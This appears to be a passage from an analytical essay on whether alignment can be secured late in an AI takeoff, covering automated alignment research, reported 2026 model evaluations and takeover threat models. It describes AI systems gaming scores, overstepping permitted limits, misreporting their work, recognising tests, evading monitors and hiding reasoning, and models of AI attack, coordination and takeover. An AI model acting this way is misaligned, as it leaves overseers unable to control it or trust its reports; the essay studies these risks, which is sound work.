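Combining many results is another fuzzy task. Suppose a company runs ten tests, each with a one-in-five chance of missing a model that is secretly working against the company. If the tests fail independently, the chance that all ten miss it is about one in ten million. But if there is a 5% chance that all ten share a flaw that makes them useless, the chance that they all miss it is at least 5%. Using AIs as researchers might make shared flaws more likely, because many copies of one model have the same training and may make the same mistakes.

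Scientists in other fields often recover from such errors. Physicists believed for decades that light travelled through a substance called the aether, until experiments and a better theory changed their minds. Bowkis and colleagues think alignment researchers can't count on this, because people might deploy a dangerous system before anyone discovers that the safety assessment was wrong. Their argument is most convincing for the first system that could do irreversible harm. With weaker systems, people have survived their mistakes and learned from them, as OpenAI did after the attack on Hugging Face.

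Chen and colleagues accept this limit on their own results. The title of their paper covers only "well-characterized" failures, although the version on Anthropic's blog is called *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. If nobody has noticed a fault or built a test for it, the agents have nothing to improve.

They also worry about faults that appear only when an AI works on its own for days. Their agents could try 150 methods in two days because each one took little time to train and test. Five agents shared the work, so each went through about 30 rounds. If each round took three days, the same search would last three months, a quarter of the year that Cotra allows for crunch time. A company could run more tests at once, but the agents would then have fewer earlier results to learn from when choosing each experiment. Capability research might move ahead meanwhile,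 since its feedback is often quicker.

Agents may also pursue a high score instead of the goal. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly agents resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of a lucky result. No reported result came from cheating. But the search for cheating relied partly on reading the agents' written reasoning, which Anthropic warns may not work on future models.

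In the final phase, AI labour could probably fix many known faults quickly. People would still have to find the unknown faults and decide when a system was safe, and current experiments give little reason to think that AI can do either for them. If those tasks remain slow, the amount of AI labour will matter less than Cotra hopes.

### Training a stronger model with a weaker one

One possible solution is to train AI on tasks that people can check and hope that it also learns to do the ones they can't. One version of this is weak-to-strong generalisation, which Collin Burns and colleagues introduced in 2023. A weak model stands in for human supervisors and trains a stronger model, which stands in for a future AI. If the weak model scores 60% and the strong model would score 80% if trained on correct answers, a strong model that scores 75% after being trained by the weak one has recovered three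 quarters of the gap.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an attempt to have AI improve this kind of training. Two human researchers spent seven days adjusting four existing methods and recovered 0.23 of the gap between two small models. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five more days, at a cost of about $18,000, and recovered 0.97.

That almost perfect result didn't carry over well. The agents had developed their methods on chat tasks. The best method recovered 0.94 on mathematics but only 0.47 on coding, and the second-best method made coding performance worse. When Anthropic tried the best method on Claude Sonnet 4, using its normal training system, it found no statistically significant improvement.

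Anthropic suggests that the agents exploited peculiarities in the small models and their data. It also points out that it tried only one method, with simple scoring. If the agents did exploit such peculiarities, the failure is little evidence of whether stronger systems develop new problems, so it supports neither gradual change nor a late surprise. But it is a good reason not to trust a result from small models until someone has repeated it on a large one.

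Anthropic recommended that future agents test their ideas on several kinds of task, and Chen and colleagues did so in their later study. The methods they developed on the original models still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, which modestly supports the gradual view. But the original models had only two to seven billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network, so even the larger ones were small. In a further experiment, agents worked for a week directly on models with 32 and 72 billion parameters and reduced all ten faults together.

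Their most relevant experiment tested one step of the process that Cotra and OpenAI are counting on, in which each system aligns the next. They asked Claude Sonnet 5 to fix ten faults in an early version of the slightly stronger Claude Opus 4.8. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data in 60 hours. The best set closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 72% for the released version of Opus 4.8, which had been through Anthropic's full alignment training.

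This is encouraging for the gradual view, but the step was small. The two models scored 156 and 158 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and the gap between Opus 4.8 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, is eight times as large. Sonnet 5 also worked to improve its results on the same kind of audit that the researchers used to measure its success. Nothing suggests that the early Opus 4.8 was trying to resist. The experiment shows that a weaker model can remove known faults from a slightly stronger one, which is the easiest part of the chain.

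### Early training or late training

In pretraining, developers train a language model on an enormous amount of text. They then train it to be helpful, behave well and do difficult tasks. If this later training determines how a model behaves, developers could correct a dangerous tendency shortly before release. But they might have to start again if the behavior is determined by pretraining, and that could take months they don't have.

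Chen and colleagues' results suggest that later training can improve a model's alignment a lot. Using about 2,400 training examples, Sonnet 5 brought an early version of Opus 4.8 close to the released model's score, which Anthropic calls roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its usual procedure. But that early version had already had some training on data relevant to alignment. The result may depend partly on that earlier training, and the experiment can't show whether it does.

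A small amount of later training can also do harm. In what researchers call emergent misalignment, training a model on harmful or risky answers in one narrow area makes it misbehave in many others. This is evidence that a minor change near the end of training can undo good behaviour that developers thought was settled. One of the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study found that training only on the style of misaligned answers didn't have this wide effect. If that is right, the content of the answers matters more than their style. The finding is from one of the two rejected papers, so it needs checking.

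Chen and colleagues didn't test whether their improvements to a model's behaviour would survive heavy training on other goals. This is the most important missing experiment, because companies give their strongest models a great deal of reinforcement learning on difficult tasks, and Pachocki has warned that this kind of training can bend a model's principles. Until someone runs the experiment, the results are better evidence that AI can produce alignment than that the alignment will last.

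### Astra's mixed results

GPT-6 Astra is more capable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls it better aligned too. OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 of its own coding tasks and found that Astra received about half as many warnings as Sol for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour. Astra was also better at keeping to the limits of what it was allowed to do. The company credits changes ranging from the mix of pretraining data to the way it graded the model during reinforcement learning, but outsiders can't tell which of these helped more.

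This appears to support the gradual view, since the stronger model behaved better. But OpenAI also found that Astra was harder to monitor. Astra had more control over the reasoning it wrote down and was less likely to include anything incriminating. In some tests where OpenAI pushed Astra to avoid detection, Astra succeeded. OpenAI has seen this mainly when it told the model to evade monitoring, and it found no sign of secret messages hidden in ordinary text.

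Worse monitoring makes better behaviour harder to confirm. Suppose an older model misbehaves in 100 tasks and the monitors catch 80 of them. If a newer model misbehaves in 80 tasks and the monitors catch 40, warnings fall by 50% even though misbehaviour falls by only 20%. Nothing shows that this happened with Astra, and OpenAI had other tests that supported the same conclusion. But a company needs its measurements to stay reliable if it wants to know whether alignment is lasting.

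An outside pre-release test gave a less favourable result. AISI put Astra through simulated computer security exercises with OpenAI's usual safeguards switched off. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that Astra completed an unauthorised attack through the software supply chain in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5, which AISI tested less. Astra sometimes went ahead even after writing in its reasoning that the action was outside its permitted limits.

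The increase may partly reflect skill. Astra must have attempted an attack in at least 29.2% of runs, but Sol may have attempted many that it couldn't complete. Still, greater skill makes a model that oversteps more dangerous. AISI also cautioned that the models may have realised they were in a simulation. Its results are compatible with OpenAI's, since a model might behave better in everyday coding but worse in a rare situation that tempts it to cross a line. The change across the three models looks more like a steep trend than a sudden turn, but three data points are too few to rule out either.

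Some of the lost visibility may come from how companies design their models. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI built Astra with looped Transformers, which run some of their layers repeatedly and so can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. The safety experts it interviewed feared that other companies would copy the technique and take it further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning at all, though they weren't necessarily worried about Astra's own reasoning. Kokotajlo urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard before other companies went that far.

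If those fears are right, a choice made for efficiency in 2026 could take away one of the main tools alignment researchers expect to use in the final phase. That would support the view that earlier decisions settle the outcome.

### The model OpenAI held back

In late September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because it had failed the company's alignment tests. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the model had become better at complex tasks but worse at staying within the limits that users set. It sometimes continued without asking permission, or used outside tools when doing so was unsafe. It was also less truthful about what it had and hadn't done.

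OpenAI had been trying to cure "model laziness", where a model gives up before finishing a hard task, and GPT-6.1 Astra had improved at this. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was difficult to make the model more persistent without also making it more willing to overstep (Mint, *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*). This resembles Soares's argument that training strengthens the pursuit of goals more reliably than restraint. But the decline in restraint was moderate and OpenAI could measure it, unlike the sudden collapse he predicts.

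OpenAI planned to investigate the cause, keep the same base model (the version before the later stages of training), and use reinforcement learning to reward the right behaviour, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*. The company was therefore assuming that later training had caused the fault, or could at least fix it.

The bet seems to have partly succeeded. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, less than two months after cancelling its predecessor. It was OpenAI's first release to meet the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that the new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, though it was more likely to leave out known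 obstacles when reporting on its work.

This episode is some of the best evidence for the gradual view. A more capable model behaved worse, the company noticed before releasing it, and a replacement was ready within weeks. It is also evidence that alignment doesn't automatically carry over from one model to the next, because the developers had to restore behaviour that GPT-6 Astra had already shown. If every new generation needs repairs like this, the final phase will have to include time for them. A company with less than two months between a new model and a dangerous one might have to choose between finishing the repair and keeping its lead.

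The replacement also showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it was in a test, and it was better at evading monitoring in some tests. thezvi argues that equal scores therefore mean OpenAI is losing ground. Suppose, for example, that both models behave perfectly when they recognise a test. If the older model recognises half of its tests and misbehaves in 10% of the rest, it misbehaves in 5% overall. If the newer model recognises 80% of its tests and also misbehaves in 5% overall, it must misbehave 25% of the time when it doesn't recognise a test, which is two and a half times the older model's rate.

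Real models are unlikely to follow that pattern so neatly. A model may recognise a test and behave no differently, and OpenAI's finding doesn't show how much recognition affected the results. The new tests may also have been harder, in which case an equal score could be an improvement. But MIRI would expect models to become more aware of tests before a late surprise, and that awareness makes good results less reassuring. OpenAI found GPT-6.1 Astra's faults because the model showed them during testing. A later model with the same faults might pass if it were better at recognising tests.

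## One dominant system or several with different strengths

Fixing one company's model, as OpenAI tried to do after cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra, settles the outcome only if no other system matters as much. If one system is far ahead when AI becomes able to take over the world (a unipolar outcome), its alignment decides nearly everything. If several systems have comparable power (a multipolar outcome), people could align one perfectly and still be harmed by another, or by how the systems interact.

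### One system far ahead

Suppose one company automates its AI research a year before anyone else. Within months its best system is better than any rival system at programming, biology, persuasion and military planning, and the company keeps most copies for its own use. The first AGI then has a definite date and owner, even if outsiders learn of both much later.

Nearly all the late alignment work that matters would happen inside that company. Its staff, its AI systems and perhaps a few government inspectors would test the leading system, look for deception, and decide whether to let it build a successor. Researchers elsewhere could suggest methods, but they would have to try them on weaker models and trust the company to use them properly.

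A company with a larger lead has more time for late alignment work, though nothing forces it to use the time that way. A company twelve months ahead can stop capability research for twelve months before a rival catches up, while a company one month ahead can stop for one month, or go 10% slower than its rival for ten.

If one system dominates, the work fails if the staff miss a fault in it, because no other system would be strong enough to contain it. The work can also fail when the system does exactly what its owners want. Cotra told 80,000 Hours that a company far ahead of its competitors might give up short-term profits, keep its progress secret, and emerge with enough power to challenge a national government. She thought this would be harder if competitors were close behind and investors were demanding earnings.

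### Several systems in front

Suppose three companies stay within weeks of one another. One company's system is the best at AI research, another's at biology, and the third's at negotiation. Each system can do 80% of intellectual tasks as well as a skilled human. If their weaknesses are unrelated, at least one of them can do 99.2% of the tasks. No single system is an AGI, but a customer who uses all three has something close to one. People could argue for years about when the first AGI arrived and who built it, and the final phase would have no clear end.

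Eric Drexler imagines comprehensive AI services, in which many specialised systems, each with a limited job, together do what people expect from a single general one. Google DeepMind's work on distributional AGI safety starts from a similar possibility, that general ability will first appear in a group of agents with complementary skills. In that case, people would need good rules for how agents interact as well as good methods for aligning each one.

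If several companies had leading systems, late alignment work would involve many more people, because each company would have to align its own. Someone would also have to decide how one company's agent should treat requests from another's, who is responsible when two agents cause damage together, and who may shut them down. Outside testers, standards bodies and governments would have to do much of this, because no company would control all the systems.

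The "alignment tax" would matter more too. This is researchers' term for the extra time, money and computing power that a safe system needs compared with an unsafe one. All the rivals might accept a tax of 1%, but if safety takes a hundred times the computing power plus three years of tests, at least one of them will probably refuse. A company with a long lead can use a method with a high tax, while companies in a close race need one with a tax low enough for all of them to accept.

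When several companies build AGI, late alignment work can fail because one careless company may be enough to cause a disaster. If five companies each have an independent 90% chance of aligning their systems, the chance that all five succeed is only 59%.

### Why leads grow or shrink

Which of these worlds arrives depends partly on how a lead changes as AI improves. If two companies follow the same growth path a year apart and both grow by 2% every year, the leader is always 2% larger. If both double every year, the leader is always twice as large. At any constant continuous growth rate *g*, a lead of *L* years makes the leader *e*^(*gL*) times as large, and this ratio stays the same over time.

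The result changes if growth speeds up. Cotra's example in the 80,000 Hours interview is growth of 2% in the first year, 4% in the second and 8% in the third. If the rate keeps doubling, it reaches 128% in the seventh year. A leader that stays exactly one year ahead is then 2% larger than the follower at the end of the first year and 128% larger at the end of the seventh.

A strong feedback loop could produce even steeper growth. Suppose output is proportional to 1/(*T* − *t*), where *t* is today's date and *T* is the future date at which the formula becomes infinite. With a lead of *L*, the leader's output is then 1 + *L*/(*T* − *t*) times the follower's. The table compares this with steady growth for a lead of 30 days.

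| Days until the formula gives infinity | Leader's size relative to follower | The same if output doubles every 180 days |
|---|---|---|
| 720 | 1.04 | 1.12 |
| 180 | 1.17 | 1.12 |
| 30 | 2 | 1.12 |
| 3 | 11 | 1.12 |

Real growth would hit limits, such as chip supply, well before the last row. But a one-month lead that hardly matters today could become very large if AI research accelerates enough. The calculation also assumes the companies never learn from each other, and they usually do.

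In 2019, Kokotajlo argued that even a gradual takeoff could give one project a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning the ability to take over the world if it chose to. He assumed that AI would be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. He thought that at several points in the last three centuries, the strongest country could have conquered the world of thirty years earlier. The best warships of 1850, for example, were obsolete by 1860. If change is 10 to 100 times faster, the necessary lead shrinks from thirty years to between about four months and three years. Leads of that size do occur. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project and still took four years longer to build its own bomb. Kokotajlo put the chance that a single project would gain a decisive advantage at 30% or more.

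*Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* later withdrew a key step in the argument, which had confused a lead measured in secret ideas with a lead measured in time. If two identical cars accelerate onto a motorway three seconds apart, the distance between them grows but they remain three seconds apart. Similarly, if each project uses only its own ideas, the leader's lead in ideas grows but its lead in time stays the same. If 90% of the leader's new ideas come from public research, which also helps the follower, the lead in time shrinks.

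For example, a company with 120 secret ideas is a year ahead of a rival that gains ten ideas a month. If public progress lets the rival gain 100 a month, and the company still has 120 secret ideas, the lead falls to just over a month.

A shorter lead might still be enough, because the necessary lead shrinks as well. If progress becomes ten times faster and the necessary lead falls from thirty years to three, a company that keeps the same lead is ten times closer to dominance, while one whose lead also falls tenfold is no closer. Whether the leader becomes dominant therefore depends heavily on how much of its progress stays private. Kokotajlo still thought that a company doing 30% of the strategically important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably gain a decisive advantage. He also pointed out that the company wouldn't have to defeat a government in a war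 if it could gain control of one through AI-assisted lobbying.

A commenter added that spying and leaks may not speed up as much as research does. If stealing a secret always takes six months, a thief today ends up six months behind. If research ran ten times faster, the same delay would leave the thief behind by as much progress as research now makes in five years.

Christiano raised a different objection to Kokotajlo's original argument. He argued that a company needs chips, energy and other firms' inventions, so one that trades should outpace one that keeps everything to itself. Someone else replied that a company can sell what its technology does without revealing how it works, as Google does with its search engine. AI companies already do this by selling access to their models, so trade alone may not let rivals catch up with the leader.

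### When a lead becomes decisive

A lead gives one system control only if that system can use it before the others can protect themselves. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, two philosophers, put this into a simple model in *The Polarity Problem*. They use "AGI" for a system that plans strategically and seeks power, which is narrower than the meaning used here. In their basic model, the first such system disables the second if

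*A* < *L* + *D*

where *A* is the time the leader needs to plan and carry out an attack, *L* is how far the second system lags behind, and *D* is the time the second system needs to build a defence. They assume that both systems take equally long to develop, so the length of takeoff cancels out.

If the second system is 15 days behind the leader and needs three days to prepare a defence, it is ready on day 18, before a 30-day attack is complete. With modest uncertainty in all three numbers, the chance that one system wins is about 0.3%. If the second system is 60 days behind and an attack takes six days, the leader almost certainly wins. Someone who expects a lag of months, but attacks and defences that take days, might put the chance of a single winner at 92% or more.

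In this model, a slow takeoff could still end with one dominant system. Suppose a rival is always 30 days behind the leader. If an attack takes 100 days and a defence takes 20, the rival is safe. If AI later cuts the attack to 25 days, the rival loses, even though the lead is still 30 days and even if the rival can now build its defence much faster.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also discuss an example from Bostrom in which the pattern of growth matters. A project takes nine months to get from human-level AI to AI that drives most of its own improvement, and three more to reach strong superintelligence. A project that starts six months ahead then has a superintelligence three months before its rival's AI starts driving most of its own improvement. In the basic model this lead makes no difference, because a finished defence works against any attacker. That assumption is hard to accept when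 only the attacker is a superintelligence, so Bostrom's example is probably the better guide to a very fast takeoff.

Attackers may also have an advantage early on. If a computer system has 100 security flaws, and attacker and defender each have the resources to find only one, there is a 99% chance that they find different flaws and the attack works. But if both can find all 100, the defender can fix every one. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein draw on the work of researchers who think heavy spending could favour defence for this reason.

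A system that can attack may still decide not to. Suppose it values victory at 100, peace at 50 and a failed attack at 0. It will attack only if it thinks its chance of success is above 50%. If a failed attack would leave it only slightly worse off than peace, at 40, a chance of about 17% is enough. People could therefore make attacks less likely by making failure worse for the attacker, for example through sanctions or retaliation. Uncertainty about who is ahead would also help, since a system that may be behind has good reason to defend itself instead.

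More rivals would also make attacks less attractive. A system with a 92% chance of beating any one rival has only a 43% chance of beating all ten, if the chances are independent, and it would have to divide its resources among them. But Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein don't conclude that people should start more AGI projects, because more projects would make it harder for humanity to decide not to build such systems, and harder to find and disable a dangerous one.

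### How close the leading companies are

Speaking to 80,000 Hours in October 2025, Cotra guessed that the leading few companies would be within a month of one another as AI began to automate a lot of AI research. She thought it might be hard to name a leader, because one company's model might have better pretraining while another's was better at software engineering. She saw little to protect a company's lead from competitors. OpenAI had been much further ahead a few years earlier but had lost that advantage.

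The evidence from 2026 is less clear. If Anthropic doubled its pace, as METR estimated, a rival that started level and stayed at the old pace would have been a year of its own progress behind after twelve months. A rival that also doubled its pace would have stayed level. METR's estimate was lower when it included other companies' models, which might mean that those companies had accelerated less, but the difference could easily be noise.

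Released models are a poor guide to who is ahead, because a company could be months ahead in private while its products look no better than anyone else's. But a more capable model doesn't always give its developer much of a lead, since the developer may be unable to release it safely, as happened with GPT-6.1 Astra.

The number of companies is also a poor guide to the number of leaders, since most of the new AI laboratories have no commercial product. An old leader could still pull away if more of its progress became private. If AI agents do a growing share of research inside companies that publish little of it, Kokotajlo's original argument would be stronger than when he withdrew it.

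The leading systems seem likely to keep different strengths for some time, since even one company's agents are much better at some research tasks than at others. Companies that train for different customers could easily produce systems with different gaps. If AI researchers can fill those gaps, as Cotra hopes, the systems will become more alike.

### If developers build the systems alike

Several systems may amount to one if they all share the same flaw. The alignment researcher Evan Hubinger calls a takeoff homogeneous if the advanced systems are built so similarly that they tend to be aligned or misaligned together. He expects this even if takeoff is slow and many organisations take part.

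Hubinger's main reason is cost. Training an advanced system takes far more computing power than running a copy, so most organisations will license or adapt an existing system. A government that doesn't trust a foreign system may train its own, but it will probably copy a design that has already worked, because a failed training run would be very expensive. Developers will also use each system to build the next one, which should pass on much of its alignment. More reckless groups will eventually be able to build something similar, but Hubinger expects much stronger systems to exist by then, which would leave those groups too weak to threaten everyone.

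If he is right, the first advanced system matters as much in a ten-year takeoff as in a ten-day one. Ten companies that rely on the same flawed method are in much the same position as one company. People could not count on aligned systems to protect them from misaligned ones, because the two kinds would rarely exist at the same time. The table combines the number of systems with the speed of takeoff.

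| Takeoff | One system far ahead | Several similar systems | Several different systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months or less | The leader's alignment settles the outcome, and late work has to fit within its lead | One shared flaw can ruin everything before anyone corrects it | Rivals have little time to agree on rules, and an early attack may decide who wins |
| Years or more | The leader has time for tests, but may misuse its power | People have time to find a shared flaw, unless the systems hide it | Systems can check one another, but conflict and gradual loss of control become the main dangers |

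A commenter on Hubinger's essay objected that systems with similar algorithms might not be similarly aligned. Companies might all start with the same kind of network but train it further for very different jobs, which could change what it tries to do. Hubinger replied that once a system is general enough, further training mostly determines which task it does. By then, the system would already be either trying to do what people ask or pursuing something else.

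OpenAI's recent models fit the critic's view better. In AISI's simulated exercises, GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks far more often than its two predecessors, and OpenAI set out to correct GPT-6.1 Astra's overstepping by changing only the later training. Hubinger could answer that all these models share one underlying fault, which shows up more often in the more skilled ones. The results can't rule that out, but they suggest that alignment can vary a lot between models from the same developer.

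Past technology supports both sides. Fighter planes were nearly all biplanes in the First World War and nearly all metal monoplanes in the Second, because competitors copied what worked. But the Manhattan Project developed two kinds of atomic bomb at once, since nobody knew which would work, and both did. Developers may fund several designs when the stakes are high enough. A second company might also copy everything that makes a system useful but leave out an expensive alignment step, which would produce the mixture of aligned and misaligned systems that Hubinger thinks unlikely.

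Hubinger expects similar systems to cooperate easily, and therefore to give little warning. If one deceptive system escapes notice in training, its copies could all wait for the same moment and then act together. The critic pointed out that people are also built alike, yet still fight and fail to coordinate. Two systems that each seek power for themselves have the same kind of goal but are rivals. Hubinger thinks misaligned systems from similar training would probably share simple substitutes for the intended goal. Those substitutes would help the systems cooperate only if they were about the world rather than each system's own success.

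The critic also expected AIs that deceive clumsily to be caught before competent deceivers appeared. Assuming gradual progress and no earlier solution to the problem, the critic gave a 90% chance that an AI's deception would do damage comparable to a crime, 60% that it would do enough damage to be huge news, and 20% that an AI would try to take over the world and fail. Another commenter compared a takeover attempt to a mutiny, in which sensible sailors keep quiet until they are strong enough to win. This is consistent with the estimates, because people can discover smaller deceptions even if they never see a failed takeover. How much those smaller cases help depends on whether companies treat them as evidence about all their systems or as a fault in one.

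### Rival systems as checks

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively think that several superintelligences would be safer than one. In their example, each new system has a 10% chance of being aligned, so a single system gives humanity a 10% chance of a good outcome. With twenty systems, there is an 88% chance that at least one is aligned, and on average two are. People and their AI allies might then bargain with the rest, much as small countries gain influence by joining alliances.

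This calculation depends on the systems being different. If all twenty share the same design and the same flaw, there is still only a 10% chance that any of them is aligned. Even if they are independent, the eighteen misaligned systems might agree among themselves and ignore the other two. Having many systems therefore provides little safety by itself. The aligned ones would need to be numerous and powerful enough that the others had to deal with them.

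Rivals could be more useful as inspectors before anyone reaches that stage. One company's AI could examine another's code, research and behaviour, and its owner would have a commercial reason to report any faults. A model from another company is a better inspector than a second copy of the same model because it is less likely to miss the same things. But companies would have to show competitors some of their most valuable secrets, or trust an outside body to run the inspection.

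### Aligned systems in conflict

Even if every company aligns its system perfectly, the owners may want incompatible things. The people in charge of an AI project will probably prefer a system that follows their orders to one that serves everybody. As more people gain systems that can improve themselves, one of those people might order theirs to hide, build up strength and attack first.

A small risk from each owner adds up. Suppose each has a 1% chance every year of attempting this. With five owners, the chance of at least one attempt is about 39% over ten years. With fifty, it is that high in a single year. Alignment research can't reduce that risk, because the systems in this example already do what their owners want.

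Commenters under an essay on this danger doubted that the first attack would win so easily. If a surprise attack could reliably disable every rival, the first owner to have that ability could also use it to stop others from building dangerous systems. If it couldn't, attacking would be a bad bet and rivals might deter one another, as the nine countries with nuclear weapons have so far done. Superintelligent advisers might also warn their owners that a war would ruin everyone. The essayist thought a handful of governments might keep the peace for a while, but not indefinitely without a better way to cooperate than people have yet found.

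Better advice may not prevent a war, because rivals have reason to mislead each other about their strength and may be unable to trust a promise not to attack. Suppose a weaker system hands over half its chips in exchange for peace. The stronger system is now even stronger, and has more reason to attack next month. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein therefore assume that the systems in their model won't settle their differences by bargaining, though they accept that large gains from trade could change this. People might be caught in the fighting even if some of the systems were on their side.

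The late work that could help most here is political and institutional. Governments could agree on limits and on how to verify them, and engineers could strengthen defences to make a first attack less likely to succeed. Some of this takes years, so leaving it until several owners had the systems would be risky.

### A slow loss of influence

People could also lose control without any attack. They might hand over one decision after another because AI makes better ones, until AI systems run most of the economy and deal mainly with each other. Each owner would have a good reason for each step, since owners who kept making decisions themselves would be slower than their competitors.

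*Nice-ish, smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades* makes this case while granting many hopeful assumptions: takeoff is gradual, the early superintelligences are somewhat kind, defences stop sudden takeovers, and the Earth is a protected zone. But in its scenario, no one has fully solved alignment and no single authority is in charge. The essay expects most biological humans to die, or to give up being human sooner than they would like, within 10 to 80 years of such a takeoff, though it describes 80 as very unrealistic.

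Natural selection acts on AI systems because software is easy to copy and change, and the systems that gather resources most aggressively will make the most copies. Suppose 1% of systems are aggressive, and the ratio of aggressive systems to others grows 20% each generation. They become half the population after about 25 generations, or roughly two years if a generation lasts a month. The kindness of the first systems then matters very little, unless they have prevented this kind of growth.

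Superintelligences that cared about people could see the danger coming and might well try to agree on a permanent safeguard. The essay accepts this but argues that they would have to do it early, while they were still dominant. Even a year's delay might be too long if AI systems experience hundreds of subjective years in that time.

The argument depends on competition lasting long enough for selection to work and on aggressive systems doing better than others, and neither is certain. In human societies, police and courts often make aggression a losing strategy, and a coalition of AI systems might do the same without complete control. According to the essay, such a coalition would have to be powerful enough to stop every outbreak of aggression and wise enough not to suppress everything else. Few governments have managed both, but none has had help from a superintelligence.

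A commenter preferred to "muddle through", without claiming that this would probably end well, and thought that trying to plan for a future nobody can yet foresee might make things harder. Someone who saw the first industrial steam engines in 1712 might have guessed that they would one day power mills, ships and trains, but couldn't have planned for all the consequences. This is a fair objection to designing a permanent safeguard now, but it is less convincing as a reason to wait. People had more than a century to adapt to steam, and on the essay's assumptions they might have only a few years before the systems they depend on stop responding to what they want.
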